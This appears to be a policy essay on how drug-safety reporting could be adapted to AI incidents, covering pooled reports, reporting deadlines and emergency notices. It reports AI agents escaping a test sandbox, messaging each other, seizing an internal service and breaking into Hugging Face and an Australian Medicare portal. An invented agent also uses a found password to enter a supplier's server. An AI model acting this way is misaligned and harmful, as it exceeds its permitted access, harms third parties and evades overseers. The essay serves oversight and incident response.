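Two invented incidents show how much the mapping from drug reports to AI reports depends on the kind of harm. In the first, a 34-year-old man talks to a chatbot for about three hours a night. After five weeks he believes it has chosen him for a mission. He stops taking his psychiatric medication and is in hospital a week later. In the second, a retailer asks an AI agent to collect wholesale prices. The agent finds a supplier's password in an old email, logs in to the supplier's server without permission, and downloads its price list and customer records.

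| Field | Chatbot | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Reporter | The man's sister | The supplier's security staff |
| Patient | Man, 34 | None |
| Product | A chatbot, whose maker can look up the version | A model, the retailer's instructions, and access to email and the web |
| Dose | Three hours a night for five weeks | One task |
| Harm | Delusion | Unauthorised access and copying of records |
| Seriousness | Hospital admission | Meets none of E2B's six criteria |
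| Other possible causes | Earlier illness, lack of sleep, missed medication | Careless instructions, a password left in an email |
| Trying again | Nobody could ethically repeat it | The developer reruns the task on a copy of the server, and the agent breaks in on 3 of 20 attempts |
| Narrative | The sister's account, and a transcript that the man may not want to share | A log of every step |

The man's case could go into an E2B message almost unchanged. MedDRA has a term for delusion, the hospital admission qualifies the case as serious, and the dates give the time from first use to harm. Dai and colleagues describe Reddit threads about similar real cases, in which people had severe mental health crises with "spiritual delusions" that ChatGPT appeared to have caused. Many had gone on for weeks, so the April update could not fully explain them.

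Such a report is weakest as evidence of cause. Somebody who talks to a chatbot for three hours a night may already be unwell, just as people who take insulin already have diabetes. Reviewers of drug reports face this problem regularly, and here they would look for patients with no earlier illness and for delusions that faded when the person stopped using the chatbot.

The agent's case fails at the first step because the drug rules require every case to have a patient. A form could replace "patient" with "affected party", and the OECD's common reporting form already accepts harms to property and the public interest, but the other medical fields would still be empty or meaningless. The cause, though, is much easier to establish than in the man's case. The log shows where the agent found the password, and the developer can repeat the task without hurting anyone, whereas doctors can rarely justify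 giving a patient a suspect drug again.

So investigators could learn a lot from one intrusion, but very little from one delusion until they had others to compare it with. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recommended in 2024 that an independent agency investigate the root causes of significant AI incidents, as investigative boards already do for transport accidents. Ansari makes a similar division, with drug surveillance as the better model for watching what AI systems do once people are using them and aviation as the better model for reporting incidents. Ansari's third model is the monitoring of bank transactions for money laundering, and none of the three fits AI exactly.

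### Do companies see the harm, and can the law make them report it?

A drug company often learns of an injury only when someone contacts it, but a chatbot company usually has the conversation on its own servers. Anthropic, for example, has a system called Clio that sorts batches of conversations with its Claude models into labeled groups to find uses that nobody had anticipated. Dai and colleagues mention it as a complement to reports from users. A company could probably build something similar to look for conversations like the man's. AI companies might then find a larger share of harms than drug regulators do, since the median study of drug reactions found that 94% went unreported.

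It is hard to decide when the company knows about an incident. Under the drug guideline, the reporting period starts when a patient posts on the company's own website, even if no employee has read the post. Applied to chatbots, this rule would treat a company as knowing everything in every conversation, so it would have to scan them all for signs of illness. Scanning would find more people like the man, but it would also mean monitoring what millions of people tell a chatbot in private.

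A narrower rule could start the clock when somebody complains or when the company's own monitoring flags a conversation. This would reward companies that monitor less, unless the law also required a minimum level of monitoring. The EU AI Act partly does this. Mengesha and colleagues note that providers of high-risk systems and of the most capable general-purpose models must collect and analyse data on their systems in use, but that neither the Act nor its code of practice specifies how to analyse it.

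Companies that build on someone else's model complicate reporting further. In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim (2025) cite a European Commission poll of consumers who had reported a problem with a product. Of these, 81% had told the shop or service provider, 26% the manufacturer and 10% a government agency (some had told more than one). If AI users behave the same way, the business that runs an app will receive most complaints, and the model's developer will receive fewer. A law that applies only to developers, as the American state laws do, would miss many complaints unless the businesses in between also had to pass them on, as distributors must under American drug law.

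#### Reports from the public

Dai and colleagues propose **aggregated individual reporting**, a channel that does not depend on companies. People who use a system, or whom it affects, report bad experiences with that system. An administrator combines the reports over time, and agreed patterns in them lead to action. They base it on VAERS, the American vaccine database. In their example for ChatGPT, the affected people are its users, a report consists of a transcript and a comment, and a pattern of dangerous flattery would lead the company to restore the previous version.

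Dai and colleagues compare VAERS with a less successful system. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau collects complaints about banks and passes them to the banks, which must reply. Customers get answers, but Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement or legislation that came from studying the complaints together, although academics who did so found worrying trends. A complaints desk for chatbots could have the same problem if nobody had the job of looking for patterns across cases.

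A developer that collects reports about its own model knows when it changed the model and can fix it, but it can also ignore what it finds. An outside body that collects them can put pressure on the developer through the press or the courts, but it knows little more than the reports contain. Ansari prefers the drug system's arrangement, in which a regulator runs the database, because it guards against companies that would hide harm. CSET found that voluntary reporting in American healthcare missed incidents and produced data that could not be compared, so it recommends combining mandatory reports from companies, voluntary reports from professionals and reports from the public.

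One objection is that the public would flood such a system with junk. Dai and colleagues take this seriously. Online crowds have organised campaigns of bad reviews, and many complaints about content filters are only about blocked sexual material. But many reports in VigiBase are also poor, and the drug system handles them by scoring each for completeness and having doctors read the important ones. Chatbot reports could be easier to check than drug reports, because a transcript shows what the chatbot wrote if the company confirms it is genuine.

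#### Whether compulsion works

Wei and Heim give evidence that reporting laws can change what companies do, and that the wording matters. One study found that laws requiring companies to report data breaches to state attorneys general reduced complaints of identity theft by about 10%. Some of these laws exempted encrypted data, and companies used the exemption even when the thieves had also taken the key. Complaints about breaches fell by 13% in states that closed this loophole. American car makers responded to vague rules by denying that defects existed or were related to safety, and one of them later recalled its cars for those defects.

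A company that fears lawsuits may respond to a reporting duty by keeping fewer records. Wei and Heim cite evidence that firms document less when they expect the documents to end up in court. To counter this, legislators could copy American drug law's requirement to keep records for ten years and its rule that a report is not an admission. In the United States, they would probably also need to keep reports out of lawsuits. In one survey that Wei and Heim cite, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if lawyers could not obtain the reports.

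The Aviation Safety Reporting System, which some cite as evidence that reporting need not be compulsory, has received over 2 million voluntary reports from pilots and others since 1975. NASA runs it, so the reports do not go directly to the regulator, and with some exceptions the regulator cannot use them to punish anyone. But when the Federal Railroad Administration set up a similar NASA-run system for American railways, only 23 of about 800 railway companies joined. Wei and Heim doubt that AI developers would behave like airlines, because the developers compete fiercely, are reluctant to share technical details, and have almost no trade unions, which help to run some of the aviation schemes.

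Gailmard and colleagues would at first require reports only for severe, narrowly defined events and make reporting milder ones voluntary, so that reports of minor events do not overwhelm officials. The list of required events could turn out too short, as California's definition of a critical safety incident suggests. Severe events are also a small share of incidents. In a hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, fewer than 1% of reported incidents caused major harm, and 82% caused none. European drug law requires reports of both severe and milder events but allows more time for the milder ones.

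### What would pooled reports reveal?

Suppose an update leads a chatbot to persuade 1 user in a million to stop taking a necessary medicine. If 500 million people use it, 500 are harmed. If 94% of these harms go unreported, as with drug reactions, 30 reports arrive worldwide. A country with a quarter of the users will receive seven or eight of them and may notice the problem alone, but a country with 2% of the users will probably receive one or none, even though ten people there were harmed. The WHO programme's reason for pooling reports therefore applies to AI too, though mostly to countries with a small share of the users.

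Pooling reports also helps analysts see who is at risk. Early in the COVID-19 vaccination campaign, doctors noticed cases of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, and at first described it as a common problem among vaccinated people. Dai and colleagues recount that later analysis of VAERS reports showed the extra risk was largely confined to younger men. They think analysts could have found this sooner by comparing groups from the start. For chatbots, an analyst would need to know the age and health of the people harmed, which a transcript may not show.

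#### Thirty reports with one cause

Patients start taking an arthritis drug on different days, and their doctors seldom know one another. If twelve of these doctors report liver damage, their agreement is evidence that the drug is causing it. A model update reaches all users at about the same time, and users talk to each other online, so agreement among their reports may be weaker evidence.

The shared timing is partly an advantage. If reports jump the day after an update and stop when the company withdraws it, this is like every patient in the world stopping a drug at once. But a television programme about chatbots on the same day would produce a similar jump, and there would be no users of the old version to compare with. A company could solve this by giving the update to a tenth of its users first. The other nine-tenths would be exposed to the same programme but still use the old model,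 so a difference in reporting rates between the two groups would point to the update.

Copying among users is harder to correct. Dai and colleagues found that some posts about the April 2025 update showed replies that users had provoked on purpose, sometimes as a joke. The problem was easy to make funny and affected almost everyone, so posts about it spread. They suspect that likes and reposts on Twitter served as a crude count of complaints, and that this helped persuade OpenAI to act. They saw no equally decisive response to the delusions, which people described one story at a time. But they accept that the delusions were also a harder problem, which restoring an old version could not fix.

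If one popular post prompts all thirty reports, they provide little more evidence than a single report. The usual statistics assume that reports are independent, so they would make a pattern look far more certain than it is. VigiBase has the same problem with the docetaxel reports that probably came from one court case.

A few companies supply most chatbots, which would also make Uppsala's screening less effective. The screening compares a product's reports with the number expected from the whole database, which works when each product is a small part of the whole. If one chatbot accounted for 60% of all AI reports and every report of delusions concerned it, the count would still be only 1 / 0.6, or about 1.7, times the expected number. The information component, Uppsala's measure, could never exceed log₂(1 / 0.6), or about 0.7. Analysts would have to compare the chatbot with its competitors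 or with its own earlier versions instead.

#### How many people used it

The number of reports depends on three things:

reports = use × harm per unit of use × share of harms reported

Mengesha and colleagues argue that raw counts of AI incidents mix all three, and they suggest comparing two periods. If the share of harms reported stays the same, it cancels out. When reports double while use triples, for example, harm per unit of use has fallen by a third. They then sort each problem into one of four categories:

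| | Use is rising | Use is falling |
|---|---|---|
| **Harm per use is rising** | Escalating: act urgently | Concentrating: protect the people still exposed |
| **Harm per use is falling** | Mitigating: keep watching | Receding: continue as before |

If the estimates are too uncertain, they decline to classify the problem. This is sensible, but the method works only if people report a steady share of harms, and publicity can change that share quickly. Lawsuits over the deaths of chatbot users received wide coverage in their example period, 2024 to 2025. Families may have become much more likely to connect a suicide with a chatbot, which would make the harm seem to grow faster than it did.

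Self-driving cars show what better data would allow. California requires companies testing them to report collisions and miles driven. In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared these compulsory reports with the press-based AI Incident Database. From July 2014 to February 2025, the database had 75 self-driving incidents, with none in more than half of the months. The reports appeared an average of 170 days after the event. They concluded that statistical models of such data cannot determine the risk by themselves, but experts can use them to judge which of six phases a problem has reached, from no known cases to rare and under control.

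For fraud with deepfakes (fake audio or video of real people), nobody records how much people use the tools. Abraham and colleagues estimated use from the number of people who had bookmarked eight popular deepfake programs on GitHub, a site for sharing code, giving older bookmarks less weight. This method is ingenious but weak, because it misses fraudsters who pay for a commercial deepfake service and counts students who are merely curious.

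AI companies already hold the missing figures for chatbots. According to Ansari, major providers count the text that each request uses as one of their existing controls. An AI company could therefore report exposure more accurately than a drug company, which has to estimate it from sales. Requiring AI companies to report exposure periodically, as EU law requires of drug companies, would supply most of the data that Mengesha and colleagues lack. However, a total number of messages would not be enough. The man in the invented case belongs to a small group who use chatbots for hours every night, and the useful denominator is the size of that group.

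This would not work for models that anyone can download and run on their own computers, because nobody counts how much people use the copies. Ansari treats this use as a gap in coverage. Drug safety has no close parallel, since even a generic medicine comes from a manufacturer with sales records.

### Would governments forward the reports?

National centres remove names from drug-safety reports before sending them to Uppsala, and the medical details that remain, such as a case of jaundice, rarely affect national security. But AI incident reports may contain information that a company or government wants to keep secret.

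The agent's log, for example, shows how the agent got into the supplier's server. If the retailer's country forwarded it to more than 160 others, it would be distributing instructions for a break-in. Wei and Heim note that sharing details of security weaknesses is risky, but that sharing information about safety hazards is essential if others are to learn from them. One log can contain both. Computer-security specialists usually tell the maker of the faulty software first and the public after a repair. That would protect the supplier, which can change its password, but the model would still tend to use stray passwords. Wei and Heim point out that such faults are probabilistic and harder to repair than faults in ordinary software.

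Trade secrets are a second obstacle. To explain an incident, a developer may have to reveal how it trained or instructed the model, and a foreign government might pass this on to a competitor. Liability is a third obstacle, because a report that is confidential in one country might reach a court in another.

One partial answer, suggested by the drug system, is to forward coded fields without the narratives. Companies that buy a search of VigiBase get this kind of data. The man's case would lose little, because his age group, the product, the length of use, the delusion and the outcome are enough to count him with others. His transcript could stay in his own country, where officials could consult it if a pattern emerged. For the agent's case, the coded fields would contain almost nothing useful, because the useful information is in the log.

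The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) collects reports of nuclear power incidents from governments. Wei and Heim explain that a country generally needs a national reporting system before it can join, as it does for the WHO programme. Unlike in the WHO programme, though, national authorities pass on only the incidents from which others can learn. This suits intrusions by AI agents, because a government could remove the dangerous details and forward the lesson. It would not suit delusions, because a national official who saw one case would probably filter it out as a personal tragedy, and nobody would see the pattern across cases.

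Governments exchange sensitive business information when they have a strong enough reason. Ansari points to the rules against money laundering, which apply in more than 200 jurisdictions. Banks report suspicious transactions to national authorities, and an international group links those authorities. Ansari thinks the system can handle criminals who move money across borders only because of these international arrangements, and that AI users can move just as easily.

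Even the EU has no equivalent of the EMA for AI. The AI Act divides incident reports between national authorities and the AI Office, and Mengesha and colleagues note that nobody has a mandate to combine them or share them with the public.

Countries would also have unequal incentives to take part. A small country with no AI developers would gain a great deal from reports about the American and Chinese models its citizens use. The United States, where many of the leading developers are based, would already have most of the reports and would be giving away information about its own companies. The WHO programme has the same imbalance, and the United States has now left WHO.

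### Who would hold the reports?

The Uppsala centre supports itself by selling a dictionary, and a body that held AI reports could in principle do the same with a dictionary of models, versions and harms. But nobody would need to buy one until regulators required companies to use its codes, so the money would arrive only after the reporting system was working. In Uppsala's case, Sweden funded the centre until the dictionary brought in money.

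Independent projects that collect reports about algorithms have struggled for money. Dai and colleagues note that foundations fund many of them and that many disappear. One that shut down was UberCheats, a browser extension that crowdsourced data on Uber drivers' pay. Government funding has also been small. Gailmard and colleagues contrast the 2024 budget of the US AI Safety Institute (now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation), which was $10 million, with the $4 billion that Amazon had invested in Anthropic.

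They also describe a more encouraging precedent. In 1988 the Morris worm, a program that spread across the internet, disrupted military and university computers. The US defence research agency then worked with Carnegie Mellon University to create a coordination centre for computer-security emergencies. The centre still receives federal money and has helped to handle thousands of software flaws. It would be well suited to cases like the agent's, since its staff already know how to tell the people who must fix a weakness about it while keeping it from everyone else.

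Trust in the holder of the reports depends largely on what it can do to the people who report. Wei and Heim find that agencies without regulatory powers tend to get more cooperation, and that regulators may even avoid asking for reports that would make them look bad. NASA's role in aviation fits this pattern, and so does Uppsala's in drug safety. But such a body cannot force a company to answer its questions. Wei and Heim found few systems that succeeded at both learning from incidents and punishing those responsible, and they suggest that separate systems might work better. The drug chain has a similar split, with national regulators enforcing the rules and Uppsala looking for patterns.

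The Uppsala centre has the right skills for the man's case: finding duplicates, coding illnesses and judging causes from incomplete accounts. But its database is for medicines and vaccines, not chatbots, which aren't normally medical devices either. Mengesha and colleagues note that by May 2026 the FDA had not approved any AI chatbot to diagnose or treat a mental disorder, although many people use general-purpose chatbots for health advice.

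Gailmard and colleagues would send AI incidents through existing systems wherever one fits, so a faulty AI medical device would go to the FDA and an AI error in a cockpit to the aviation system. This would avoid building a new body for those cases, but it would also scatter reports about the same model among several agencies. Wei and Heim describe a similar problem in American computer-security law, which has at least 45 reporting requirements across 22 federal agencies. Some of the requirements are duplicates, and combining the data is difficult. A shared case number and a common code for the model would let somebody link the scattered reports. E2B provides these identifiers for medicines, but the OECD's form currently lacks them for AI.

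## Where the chain is too slow for an AI emergency

A shared case number would help people find every report about the same AI model, but it would not make the reports arrive sooner. For many drug harms the delay is tolerable, because the chain is mainly meant for learning from many cases. A regulator that adds a warning to a label after two years still protects people who take the drug from then on. Reacting to a single event, however, requires information within hours, even if some of it turns out to be wrong.

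An emergency here is an event whose harm grows faster than reports about it arrive. If the harm doubles every D days and a report takes L days to reach somebody who can act, the harm has grown by a factor of 2^(L/D) by then. The table uses L = 15, the number of days drug companies get to report a serious reaction.

| Harm doubles every | Growth in 15 days |
|---|---|
| 60 days | 1.2 times |
| 15 days | 2 times |
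| 3 days | 32 times |
| 1 day | About 33,000 times |

The hypothetical arthritis drug injures the livers of a steady two patients a month, so a 15-day wait means about one more injured patient. A computer attack that spreads from machine to machine could belong at the bottom of the table, and so might an agent that passes what it learns to other agents.

The definition is hard to apply at first because nobody knows the doubling time on the first day. Officials have to rely on cruder signs, such as whether the event is still going on and whether anything would stop it from spreading. Two incidents in 2026 involving OpenAI's agents give some idea of how much people knew and when.

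### The breach of Hugging Face

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack computer systems, in an environment that was supposed to keep them off the internet. Some agents got out and broke into Hugging Face to look for answers to the test. Most of the dates below come from the technical report OpenAI published in August.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Who learned of it |
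|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | Agents in training leave each other messages and reach the internet without permission | One team at OpenAI |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, and on-call staff advise that the hacking test need not stop | OpenAI's on-call staff |
| 5 July | After a second alert, staff find that agents have taken control of an internal software service, and shut it down | OpenAI's incident responders, and the software's maker a day later |
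| 7 July | The tests resume | OpenAI |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again | Apparently nobody |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the attack | The public, but not whose agents they were |
| 19 July | A third alert | OpenAI's security staff |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack | OpenAI and Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces its part in the attack | The public |
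| 26 August | OpenAI and two outside research groups publish their findings | The public |

Hugging Face had reported the intrusion to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but as a worried customer asking whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

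If a 15-day deadline had run from 20 July, when OpenAI knew what had happened, the report would have been due on 4 August. That would have made no difference, because OpenAI told Hugging Face at once. If the deadline had run from the start of the break-in, the report would have been due on 26 July, almost two weeks after the break-in ended. If it had run from the first alert, on 27 June, the report would have been due on 12 July, while the break-in was under way.

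A 72-hour deadline that ran from either of the first two alerts would have produced a report by 8 July, three days before the break-in. But as far as OpenAI's staff knew at that point, the agents had harmed nobody outside the company, and its incident-response leaders had not realized that the agents were working together. OpenAI concedes that it could have responded sooner to some early signals.

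The starting date depends on when a single AI incident begins and ends, a question that Sidhu and colleagues list as unsolved. This incident might have begun in May, in June or on 11 July. It is also unclear whether it had ended by 13 July, because on 19 July agents in another test were still gaining unauthorised access inside OpenAI's own network.

The evidence about the early alerts comes only from OpenAI. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company asked the outside researchers, METR and Redwood Research, to examine only the period from 7 to 13 July, which excludes both alerts. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that the researchers also agreed not to examine whether OpenAI had acted properly on what it knew.

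### The Australian Medicare portal

The second incident happened before the first, but OpenAI discovered it later. An OpenAI agent was researching medical spending for an internal test when it broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the aftermath from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister released to parliament in November.

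| Date in 2026 | Event | Who learned of it |
|---|---|---|
| 18 June (19 June in Australia) | The agent enters the portal and copies public and non-public data | Nobody |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident | OpenAI |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a Services Australia address meant for tip-offs from the public | Nobody that day |
| 11 September | Staff find the email in a daily check of the inbox | The agency's cybersecurity team |
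| 15 September | The agency confirms the weakness and takes the portal offline | Australia's signals intelligence agency |
| 17 September | The agency briefs its minister's advisers | The minister's office |
| 19 September | The minister's team tells other ministers | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute |
| 24 September | The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announces the breach | The public |

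On the facts now known, the breach did little damage and was not an emergency. OpenAI found no sign that the agent had seen patients' records, and the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, described the information as "not particularly sensitive", according to WBOI's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026). But the government could not be confident of this until OpenAI gave its officials a technical briefing on 22 September, three months after the breach. In the meantime, anyone else who found the same weakness could have used it.

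### Slow to notice, slow to pass it on

The two incidents were slow for different reasons.

| Stage | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| From break-in to the developer noticing | 9 days | Up to 55 days |
| From noticing to telling the victim | Same day | At least 29 days |
| From telling the victim to closing the hole | Hugging Face had already stopped the attack | 5 days |

Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did and, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, ended it two days after detecting it. No reporting deadline could have shortened the nine-day delay, because OpenAI had nothing to report until it knew that the agents were its own.

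In the Medicare case, OpenAI took 55 days to notice the incident and another 29 days to send its email. A 15-day deadline running from 12 August, when it noticed, would have brought the email forward by 14 days, and a 72-hour deadline by 26 days. Neither would have shortened the first delay. Australia might still not know about the incident if OpenAI hadn't begun searching old records for misbehaviour after the Hugging Face attack. The company found it only because of that search, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

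The Australian authorities did not notice either. Albanese said the government's inquiry would ask why, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). In drug safety, too, doctors' failure to suspect a medicine delays reports far more than the company's 15-day reporting period does.

OpenAI said it spent the 29 days "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. It is natural to want to check the facts before reporting, and government agencies can be slow to report too. A federal audit found that Services Australia took at least 50 days to report 117 of 165 serious data breaches (71%) to the privacy regulator after learning of them, according to iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure*.

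### What the law required

Neither incident clearly triggered a reporting law. California officials judged that the Hugging Face attack did not meet the state's reporting threshold, and the Medicare breach, which injured no one and did little damage, presumably did not meet it either. New York's and Illinois's laws had not taken effect.

OpenAI told the European Commission about the Hugging Face incident, whether or not it had to. Commission officials said that both OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models had broken into three organisations during tests, informed them before the incidents became public, according to Reuters' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026). If so, the Commission heard from OpenAI by 21 July at the latest, about a day after the company had worked out what happened.

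The Commission has moved much more slowly since. Both companies answered its questions on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reports that the Commission plans to open formal proceedings in December or January, though a spokesperson confirmed only the requests for information. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that a Commission official has said the AI Act does not apply during testing but does once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market. Some lawyers think the Act covers only models already on the market.

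No law has come to light that clearly required OpenAI to tell the Australian government about the Medicare breach. Officials advised their minister on 18 September that the breach had no regulatory implications. The government hopes to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027.

### Faster channels in medicine

Regulators have never relied on case reports alone for urgent problems. They also require companies to report an emerging safety issue within three days, and two other measures are closer to what is needed for AI emergencies.

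The first deals with defective batches. If a manufacturer finds glass in its vials, the regulator acts without waiting for patients to be harmed. Britain's MHRA classes defects by severity. A life-threatening defect calls for immediate action, at night and at weekends if necessary. A defect that could cause less serious harm calls for action within 48 hours, and a minor one within five days. European regulators also run a rapid alert system. A country that finds a life-threatening defect uses it to warn the others while acting at home, even if the batch may never have reached them.

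Batch alerts can be this fast because the evidence is simple. A laboratory can test the vial, the batch number identifies the other vials affected, and nobody has to prove that the defect has injured anyone. Some AI faults are like this. A developer that can make a model misbehave on demand knows which version to withdraw and can withdraw it for every user of its own service at once, although it cannot recall copies that people have downloaded.

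Fast alerts do not help if nobody is looking for the defect. In July 2018 European regulators recalled blood-pressure tablets containing valsartan from the Chinese manufacturer Zhejiang Huahai because the tablets contained a substance that probably causes cancer. EMA linked the contamination to a 2012 change in the manufacturing process, so patients may have taken contaminated tablets for six years before the alert, which took days to issue.

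The second channel is the International Health Regulations, a binding agreement among nearly all countries on outbreaks and other threats that might cross borders. A country must be able to assess an urgent event within 48 hours. If the event may be an international emergency, the country must notify WHO within 24 hours of that assessment, then send details such as laboratory results and case numbers. Each country has a focal point that WHO can reach at any time.

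The assessment uses four questions:

- Is the effect on public health serious?
- Is the event unusual or unexpected?
- Is there a significant risk that it will spread to other countries?
- Is there a significant risk of restrictions on travel or trade?

A country must notify WHO if at least two of the answers are yes. A few diseases, such as smallpox, always require notification. WHO may also act on reports from other sources, such as doctors or the press, and ask the country concerned to verify them. The country then has 24 hours to give a first reply.

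These rules did not prevent long delays over Ebola in West Africa. Investigators later traced the outbreak to a child who fell ill in Guinea in December 2013. WHO announced the outbreak on 23 March 2014, but its director-general did not declare an international emergency until 8 August, when nearly 1,000 people had died. A rule about the first 72 hours could not have shortened the three months before WHO was notified or the more than four months between notification and the declaration.

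### A notice first, a record later

AI incident reporting could copy this arrangement by separating the first warning from the case report. Drug regulators accept incomplete reports from clinical trials but still expect them in a standard form, whereas the first warning of an AI incident should be more like a telephone call.

| | Immediate notice | Full case record |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline | 24 hours after assessing the event, with at most 48 hours for the assessment | 15 days, then updates |
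| Recipient | A duty officer who answers at any hour | The authority that keeps the incident database |
| Contents | Which system, what it seems to have done, whether it has stopped, who may be affected, whom to call | Model version, task, logs, causes, harm, repairs |
| Standard of proof | Reasonable suspicion | The findings of the investigation |
| Correcting an error | The company withdraws the notice without penalty | The company amends or cancels the record under the same case number |

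The limit on assessment time matters most. The health regulations limit the time for both assessment and reporting, while the EU's three-day rule for emerging safety issues sets no limit on assessment. OpenAI spent at least 29 days reaching its conclusions about Medicare. If the health regulations had applied to its discovery of 12 August, OpenAI would have had to report it by 15 August, a Saturday. Services Australia confirmed OpenAI's claim about a day after it began checking, and took the portal offline that evening. At the same pace, the hole would have been closed about four weeks earlier.

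The four questions would also need adapting. An AI version might ask whether the event is serious, whether it is unusual, whether it could spread or has already crossed a border, and whether the developer has lost the ability to stop it. The Hugging Face attack would have qualified as serious and unusual. The Medicare breach would not have counted as serious, because Australian officials rated its impact "low". But it was the first of its kind in the country and an American company's agent had caused it, so it would have met the second and third criteria, which would have been enough.

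The duty officer would need to take calls from victims as well as developers. Hugging Face knew about the attack a week before OpenAI did. If a duty officer had asked all frontier developers on 16 July whether their agents were involved, and given them a day to reply, OpenAI might have found the connection on 17 July instead of 20 July. This assumes OpenAI could have searched its records that quickly, which is far from certain.

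In the Medicare case, the agent was American and the victim Australian, so the officer's most useful call would have been to another country. A network of national duty officers could handle such calls, as focal points do for disease. The planned channel between the United States and China might do the same for those two countries, if companies gave their governments enough information to share through it.

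Companies already publish early, incomplete accounts when it suits them. OpenAI (2026) called the findings in its 21 July statement preliminary and added details a week later. Hugging Face's first notice mentioned limited internal datasets and credentials. According to the blog post *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Hugging Face published a full timeline and findings about customers' content eleven days later, and on 30 July it corrected what it had written about the role of third parties. The corrections did no obvious harm, and waiting for the final version would have left customers uninformed for two weeks.

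OpenAI also has a scheme for publishing incidents at different speeds. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* explains that incidents affecting third parties go on a "Slow Track", partly for security reasons. The company published the scheme on 16 September with six incidents, and left out the Medicare incident. An open security hole can be a reason to delay publication, but it doesn't justify waiting to call the victim privately.

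### False alarms

A low standard of proof will produce many mistaken notices, and people who receive mostly worthless notices will eventually stop reading them carefully. Services Australia checked its inbox only once a day, and its minister said the inbox attracted hoaxes.

Hoaxes are the easier part of the problem. There are few frontier developers, so each could have a verified line to the duty officer, separate from messages sent by strangers. The workload also looks manageable, even if nearly all the notices are false alarms. If 30 developers each sent one notice a week, the officer would receive about 1,560 a year, or about four a day, and spending an hour on each would take half a working day.

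Honest notices about ambiguous events are harder to judge. OpenAI's on-call staff investigated the 27 June alert and decided the test could continue, though they knew the systems far better than any official would. A duty officer with the same facts would probably have agreed. But the officer would not have needed the test results, and a second notice on 5 July, about the same test and a more serious intrusion, might have led the officer to ask why the tests were resuming two days later.

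### Secrecy

A leaked notice about a security hole could help attackers, and it could embarrass the company or the government. After OpenAI's email, Australian officials worried that the company would go public before they were ready, and Services Australia's security chief planned to ask it not to announce anything unless both sides agreed.

The first notice can leave out nearly everything an attacker would want. The officer needs to know that a portal has a weakness and whose portal it is, and the details can go directly to the people who will repair it. OpenAI did this when it told Medicare how its agent had got in.

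Leading developers, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, have agreed to share information with one another about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) notes that it is unclear how they use the agreement. The agreement does not obviously include governments or victims such as Services Australia.

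The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness* suggests a trusted intermediary that would collect sensitive reports from companies and governments and share them in anonymous or combined form. The Future Society, a non-profit that works on AI governance, drew its recommendations from a closed meeting of 36 experts in December 2025, and does not claim that all the experts agreed. Anonymous sharing would suit lessons for the industry, but it would be useless in an emergency, when the victim must know whose agent is in its system.

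### Nobody with the power to act

A warning achieves little if the person who receives it can only record it. WHO declared the Ebola emergency late, and even then it could only recommend measures to governments. The Future Society similarly complains that most technical expertise on AI is in AI safety institutes, which cannot enforce anything, while the regulators who can impose penalties lack that expertise.

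In both 2026 incidents, the people who most needed the information already had the power to act on it. Services Australia could switch off its own portal, and Hugging Face could defend its own servers. OpenAI halted the hacking tests on 20 July, and by 25 July it had stopped all work with the model mainly responsible. For incidents like these, a duty officer would be useful even if all they could do was phone the organisations involved.

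An emergency is harder to handle when a developer refuses to stop or an attack has too many victims to call. The Future Society recommends emergency powers with explicit thresholds, a named leader, and regular drills, because many existing response plans have never been tried. It also recommends automatic "circuit breakers" inside companies, modelled on the rules that halt a stock exchange when prices fall too fast. Such a breaker might have stopped OpenAI's test on 27 June without anyone judging whether the alert was serious. It would also stop many harmless tests, so companies will want to set the threshold high.

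The Future Society doubts that detecting and responding to incidents can be enough for the worst ones, however fast the detection. In the table of doubling times, a harm that doubles daily grows eightfold before a report is due, even under a 72-hour rule. Preventing such an event depends on containment before the test begins, which no reporting system can provide.

Legal responsibility is also unsettled. Fischer and Presta, writing for the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), a Washington think tank, point out that the main American law against hacking requires proof that somebody intentionally gained access without permission. When an AI agent acts on its own, it is not obvious who that person would be.

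### Which near misses to report

The Future Society wants to require immediate reports of severe incidents but keep reports of near misses voluntary. GovAI would require both. The two alerts at OpenAI are a good test of whether voluntary reporting is enough. On 6 July, the day after the second alert, OpenAI told the maker of the compromised software about the flaw its agents had found, so it was not hiding the event. But it treated the event as a software problem and restarted the tests. It seems unlikely that the same staff would have voluntarily told the government that their agents had escaped control.

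Requiring reports of every near miss would bring back the problem of false alarms, so the requirement could start with only those in which an agent gains access that its developer did not intend to give it. This category is narrow enough to check from logs, and it would have covered both alerts.

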